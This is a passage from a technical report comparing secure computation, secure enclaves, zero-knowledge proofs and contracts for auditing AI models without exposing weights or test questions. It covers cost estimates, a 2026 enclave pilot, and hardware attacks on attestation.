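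Multiple-choice questions need only one token per answer, so they test a language model's knowledge with the least computation. However, current models often reason at length before they answer. A model that has to answer immediately may do worse than in normal use, so the test can understate its abilities. A low score could be a reason for further testing, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

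Running a probe on existing text takes about as much computation as asking a multiple-choice question, because a model can read all the tokens of a text in a single pass. Writing the same text takes one pass per token. The auditor could therefore prepare the texts in advance or choose a probe that works on questions alone. If the probe has to judge the model's own secret answers, the parties must first generate those answers one token at a time.

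If the auditor is willing to reveal the questions, long answers could be tested more efficiently, because a model can read a finished answer in one pass but writes one token at a time. The developer would run the model normally and submit its answers. The parties would then pass each question and answer through the secure computation once and check that every token is the one the committed model would have chosen. This proposed test works only if the model always picks its most likely token, and small rounding differences would cause some mismatches.

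For secret questions, the auditor could use a small public model to guess the next few tokens. The secure computation would check the guesses in one pass and keep those that match the secret model's choices. If each pass kept four tokens on average, a 500-token answer would need 125 passes instead of 500. Ordinary chatbots use this technique, called speculative decoding, and Das and colleagues mention in their survey a 2025 system that applies it to private inference. In an audit, the developer would learn how many guesses were correct in each pass, which reveals a little about the answers.

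Agent tasks are far from feasible. An agent that writes software or attacks a test network may produce 100,000 tokens one after another. At 98 seconds per token, a single task would take almost four months. Storing intermediate results helps less here, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. By the end of the task, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer would compute about 100 million attention scores for every new token. If each score needed a key of about a kilobyte, the keys would total about 100 gigabytes per token.

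Tools cause further problems because someone has to run the agent's commands on an ordinary computer, and whoever does can see them. If the auditor runs them, it sees a large part of the model's output. If the developer runs them, it learns what the test is about. This is a serious gap, since tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking increasingly involve tools.

### How far costs would have to fall

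A reasonable goal would be 1,000 answers of 500 tokens in one week on one set of machines. That allows 1.2 seconds per token. At 1 gigabyte per second, the helper could deliver 1.2 gigabytes of material in that time. The table shows how far the Shark-type system is from this goal if every token needs a full pass. The last two rows use the extrapolations above.

| Weights | Online time per token | Speedup needed | Material per token | Reduction needed |
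|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 98 s | 80-fold | 563 GB | 470-fold |
| 70 billion | 8 min | 400-fold | 3 TB | 2,500-fold |
| 405 billion | 27 min | 1,350-fold | 11 TB | 9,000-fold |

Extra machines could close much of the time gap. With 100 sets of machines, the 7-billion-parameter model would meet the goal, and the 405-billion-parameter model would need to run only 14 times faster. The volume of material is a harder problem because adding machines does not reduce it.

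Storing intermediate results could reduce key size the most, by up to about 100-fold for answers of this length. If LightShark's two-thirds reduction in traffic also applied to the one-time key material, the two savings together would bring the 7-billion-parameter model down to about 2 gigabytes per token, close to the goal. A 405-billion-parameter model would still need about 30 times the goal.

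Replacing comparison keys with polynomials could reduce data traffic further. The helper in Wang and colleagues' protocol sends 192 bytes for each value (12 numbers of 16 bytes), whereas a comparison key takes up about a kilobyte. But this method requires retraining the model, and nobody has shown that this works for large language models. Making the keys in Xue and colleagues' protected hardware would remove the need to deliver them, if both parties trusted the hardware.

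The simplest way to reduce the delay from rounds of communication is to move the machines closer together. The 3,000 exchanges in the example take three and a half minutes at 70 milliseconds each, but only three seconds at 1 millisecond each. A 1-millisecond exchange is realistic between two data centres in the same city. Huang and colleagues caution that collusion is harder to rule out when all the machines are in one place, so two nearby sites with different owners would be a reasonable compromise.

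Better protocols can also reduce the number of rounds. Mosformer compares two hidden numbers in 18 rounds, while two earlier maliciously secure systems needed 29 and 460. SMASH's online phase takes a constant number of rounds. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system for delegating a language model's computations to a server and calls reducing communication rounds an important goal for private inference.

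In semi-honest systems, nonlinear functions such as softmax and GELU usually take most of the time. This may change once the parties no longer have to deliver keys. In the hardware-based design of Xue and colleagues, nonlinear functions take only 3.4 percent of the time for a BERT-base query, while matrix products with tags take 68 percent. Each of the design's three tags per value adds about 13 seconds to a 63-second query of LLaMA2-7B. Even if a better method of checking eliminated the time spent on tags, the query would run only about 2.6 times faster.

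Faster chips would speed up the matrix products, but Huang and colleagues note that computing power usually improves faster than networks do. They expect this trend to favour homomorphic encryption, which needs more computation than MPC but much less communication.

Checking a computation is already much faster than hiding it. When users need proof that a server computed correctly but don't need privacy, *Maverick* runs Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, at 7 to 15 tokens per second on a laptop and 24 to 33 on a desktop.

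## Choosing between secure computation, secure hardware and proofs

Secure computation can already test a small classifier, but generating long answers from a large language model this way could take years. An auditor could instead run the test inside protected hardware, have the developer prove its answers, or rely on a contract. The options differ in whom the parties must trust, what stays secret, what tampering they catch, who can check the result, and how large a model they can handle.

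### How a secure enclave earns trust

A secure enclave works much like the trusted machine in an ideal function. Both parties send it their secrets. It runs the agreed program at close to normal speed and releases only the agreed output.

Trask and colleagues trace this trust back to the chip factory. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company running the machine sees only scrambled data there.

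Before sending any secrets, each party checks what the enclave is running. This check is called attestation:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
2. The chip signs the hashes, together with a random number from the party that is checking and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
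3. The party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can work out the correct hash.
4. If everything matches, the party sends its secrets over an encrypted connection tied to the enclave's public key.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, stresses that attestation can show that the right model processed the right input and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not that the model's judgement was good. He proposes a signed record that links hashes of the input, the model and the scoring rules to the time and the output. If an auditor published such a record, anyone who trusted the chip's manufacturer could check it.

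A correct hash gives an auditor little assurance if the program contains secret code. A developer's software for running its model may contain trade secrets, but hidden code could also copy the auditor's questions and send them out. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, each side may hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding two matrices and excludes anything that can send data over a network.

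### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested whether two organisations could share control of an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, supplied the system. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only the approved code. According to Beers and Toner, the run took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. The test was very small, using the public GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

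In the pilot published in November 2026, both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on questions from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions to try to draw harmful content out of the model in a Singaporean context.

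The enclave ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of protected memory. Google sent the weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the MLCommons questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. This let people judge difficult cases, but AVERI learned much more about the model than it would have from a total score.

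Trask and colleagues, who include staff of the participating organisations, don't report the scores or the running time. They put the computing overhead below 5 percent, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post rather than from measurements in the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

They also admit three gaps:

- **Hidden code.** Google's software for running Gemini used proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
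- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys.
- **The attestation check.** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. In the pilot, however, the cloud company also owned the model and verified the attestation, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it was auditing. The pilot is good evidence that cooperating organisations can run such a test, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement would stop a developer determined to cheat.

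The pilot also used only one graphics processor. Its 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion 16-bit weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such processors working together. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters as their next step.

### Attacks on enclave hardware

Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service from the H100's protection, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted signing keys from machines with Intel's TDX technology, which the pilot also used. They could then forge attestations, including those for Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

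TEE.fail requires physical access to a machine, which a developer has if it owns the data centre. The developer could use a stolen key to make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. The auditor would then send its questions straight to the developer, which could also make up the score.

Moving the machine to the auditor's premises would put the weights at risk instead. A neutral data centre with guards or locks from both sides would be better. The parties should also choose an attestation service that neither of them runs.

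### Audits by zero-knowledge proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test itself and proves that it did so correctly. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZKAudit with three steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes commitments to its training data and its weights.
2. **Prove.** It proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, starting from random weights or a public model.
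3. **Answer.** An auditor sends a function to compute. The developer publishes the output, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The proof of training can show things that a test of the finished model can't, such as whether any training image closely resembles a copyright holder's work. It doesn't show that the training data were sound, since someone could have tampered with them before the developer committed to them. An auditor interested only in the model's behaviour can skip the proof.

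Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested image classifiers and a small film recommender. With the most precise arithmetic they tried, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A copyright audit of about 1,000 flower photographs cost $108. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. They compare this with the average cost of a large American company's financial audit, $13 million.

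ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture to the auditor but not its weights. The developer sees the auditor's questions, because whoever makes the proof has to run the model on them, and only the developer has the weights.

A developer that commits to a model before seeing the auditor's questions can't tune that model to them, but it could tune its next one, so the auditor needs new questions for each audit. The developer also sees the result first and may withhold the proof, so the auditor should announce beforehand that it will treat a missing proof as an incomplete audit.

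Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reject MPC partly because of its data traffic. They estimate that training an eight-layer image network with protection against malicious parties could require sending 5 petabytes of data and cost $450,000. But most audits test an already trained model, which needs far less traffic. Wang and colleagues measured 70 megabytes per photograph for AlexNet, so a test with 1,000 photographs would send about 70 gigabytes online.

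### Proofs for large language models

In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs to require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the work as a possible tool for checking whether companies comply with limits on AI development.

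Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single H100 made proofs at about 110 tokens per second. This takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. Each request of 1,024 tokens produces a 19-megabyte proof, which an ordinary processor can check in about 17 seconds without the weights. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

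This appears to be the largest language model with a published proving time. A possible exception is the DeepSeek model that *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes translating into a provable form, since DeepSeek has released models with more than 600 billion weights.

*Sable* (2026) compares the systems by dividing proving time by the number of weights in use and the number of tokens. This gives 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, the system for models with up to 13 billion weights, and 0.56 trillionths for FlashProve. FlashProve is about 54 times faster by this measure, although newer hardware accounts for some of the difference. *Sable*'s own system achieves similar speeds and reproduces every rounding step exactly, but it doesn't yet hide the weights.

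Single requests take longer than the rate of 110 tokens per second suggests. *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one next token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The 110-token rate may come from proving many requests together. Proving one-token answers to 1,000 questions of that length would take between 3 and 16 hours on one H100, depending on which figure is used. Secure computation would take about 27 hours online for a model with 7 billion weights, but it would also hide the questions.

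Faster proofs also help tie an audit to the live service. The 300 random spot checks that could have taken 75 hours with zkLLM would take about five hours with FlashProve, even on a much larger model, assuming requests of about 1,000 tokens. If a provider proved one answer in 1,000, its computing costs would rise by roughly 7 to 10 percent.

A proof should also cover a commercial service's hidden system prompts and reasoning without revealing them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to do this without changing how the provider runs its model. Its main demonstration took about 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-0.6B, which is much smaller than commercial models. There is still no formal argument that the faster version of the proof reveals nothing.

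### What Maverick adds

*Maverick* (unrelated to the Llama model of the same name) avoids computationally heavy proofs by having the user check the server's matrix products, which make up most of the work, and compute the rest locally.

Suppose one layer of a public model has the rows (7, 9) and (4, 2), and the inputs are 5 and 3. The correct outputs are 62 and 26. To check them, the user picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and combines the rows in those proportions:

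2 × (7, 9) + 3 × (4, 2) = (26, 24)

Applying this combined row to the inputs gives 26 × 5 + 24 × 3 = 202. Combining the outputs in the same proportions also gives 2 × 62 + 3 × 26 = 202. If the server had reported 63 instead of 62, the second sum would have been 204. A server that doesn't know the random numbers can't reliably make its errors cancel.

For a large matrix, combining every row takes as long as computing the outputs. *Maverick* therefore describes applying an error-correcting code first and then combining only a few rows. Without the code, this could easily miss a single false output. The code spreads any error over many positions, so a small random sample will probably include it. Anyone can prepare the encoded matrices in advance. With matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, the user's work took 7 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the full multiplication.

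The user can also hide its questions by adding masks, but this requires a fast connection to the server. The server does almost no extra work in either case.

*Maverick* requires everyone involved to know the weights, so it can't replace secure computation or proofs when the weights are secret. It could help an auditor who lacks the hardware to run a large open model, or who wants to rent computing power for a public grader.

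*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that methods for hiding a user's input, including MPC, can also make it possible to check the answers with little extra computation. This may eventually be an alternative to calculating tags for every value in a secure-computation audit.

### Access under contract

The auditor and the developer can also rely on a contract. The auditor either works under supervision at a secure site or tests the model through an interface, with the developer promising not to keep the questions. The contract sets penalties for copying weights, keeping questions or misreporting results.

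Contracts work for models of any size, and for long answers, agents and tools. The auditor can ask follow-up questions when an answer is surprising, and can test the model with the filters and system prompt that customers get. Nobody has to retrain or approximate the model. Financial auditors already see companies' most sensitive records under contract, and both sides have reputations to protect. The cryptographic and hardware methods also need contracts, to settle who may test what and who may publish the result.

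Trask and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test questions confidential, but object that the parties must still trust each other not to leak the questions, even by accident. Beers and Toner add that this kind of access is hard to scale because it often requires lengthy legal agreements, a secure site or strict limits on the questions.

Penalties have the same weakness here as in a contract with a helper. A $50 million penalty with a 2 percent chance of discovery is an expected loss of $1 million, which may be less than the value of a good test result.

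Auditors could improve their odds of discovering a breach. They could plant a few questions about invented facts and check whether the developer's later models know the answers. At a secure site, they could bring their own computer to hash the weights, then watch the developer load the same file. Both methods are proposals, and neither would catch every breach.

### The methods side by side

| | MPC with a helper | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Contract |
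|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the parties must trust | A helper that follows the protocol and colludes with nobody | The chip manufacturers, the machine's guards and the authors of any hidden code | Nobody, apart from a one-time setup in some systems | Each other's staff |
| What stays hidden from the auditor | Weights | Weights and, if needed, architecture | Weights | Weights, if the contract says so |
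| What stays hidden from the developer | Questions | Questions | Nothing | Nothing, apart from what it promises not to read |
| Tampering caught | Changes to the computation | Changes to the software, unless someone steals a chip's keys | Any output that the committed model would not give | Whatever the auditor notices |
| Whom the result convinces | The two parties, and others who trust their signatures | Anyone who trusts the hardware and the attestation | Anyone who checks the proof | Anyone who trusts the auditor |
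| Feasible size | Small classifiers, and perhaps 7 billion weights with one-token answers | Models that fit on one protected processor, with clusters as the next step | 400 billion weights | Any |

The methods also differ in whether a developer can stop the audit after seeing a bad score. A helper can prevent this by holding back the output mask. An enclave can send the score only to the auditor, so the developer could still switch off the machine but wouldn't know the result. With a proof, the developer always sees the result first. Under a contract, the developer usually sees the answers as the model produces them.

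### Three worked choices

Suppose a government auditor wants to know whether a model with a trillion weights gives real help with biological weapons. The questions are dangerous, so they must stay secret, and experts need to read the full answers. Secure computation would be far too slow for a model this large, and a proof would reveal the questions to the developer.

The best fit is an enclave in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The enclave would have to span many processors, which the pilot didn't attempt. If no suitable cluster is available, the auditor should test at a secure site under contract, with only a few security-cleared members of the developer's staff present.

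The choice of an enclave would change if someone found a practical way to extract its keys remotely, because guards can't prevent a remote attack. It would also change if the auditor were willing to show the developer the questions, because the developer could then commit to its weights, answer the questions and prove that the answers came from those weights.

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 confidential loan records and wants to know whether a bank's small credit-scoring classifier treats two groups differently. The bank wants to keep its model secret, and the regulator can't share the records. Both need only one number, the gap between the groups' average scores.

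Secure computation with a helper fits well here. A network with 50 inputs and 64 hidden units performs about 3,300 multiplications per applicant, or 33 million for 10,000 applicants. At the speed Asterisk reached with 100 parties, this would take about 11 minutes. The bank should commit to the model beforehand, and a check such as Arc's could confirm that the bank entered the committed weights.

If the bank and the regulator couldn't agree on a helper, they could generate the random material themselves, since the extra computation would be manageable for such a small model. If the bank already held the test records, a zero-knowledge proof would be better because customers and courts could check it too. The bank might also attach a proof to every credit decision, showing that the audited model made it.

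**A public claim about a benchmark score.** Suppose a developer wants to convince customers, journalists and rivals that its new model gets 85 percent of the questions right on a benchmark whose questions are public. A zero-knowledge proof suits this best, because nobody has to trust an auditor or a chip manufacturer. With FlashProve, 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs, which one ordinary processor could check in about five hours.

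The score may still be misleading if the model saw the questions in training, or if the developer tested many versions and published only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and others (2025), who found that one developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. If 27 versions all had a true accuracy of 85 percent and their scores on 1,000 questions differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about 2 percentage points too high. The developer should therefore commit to one version before testing it, or publish the results of every version it tried.

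If the benchmark were private, an enclave would be the better choice, since the benchmark's owner wouldn't want the developer to see the questions. Very long answers could make it impractical to prove them all. If the model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, proving 1,000 answers on one H100 would take at least 50 hours, and probably much longer because each token draws on more earlier text. In that case, the developer could commit to all its answers and prove a random sample.
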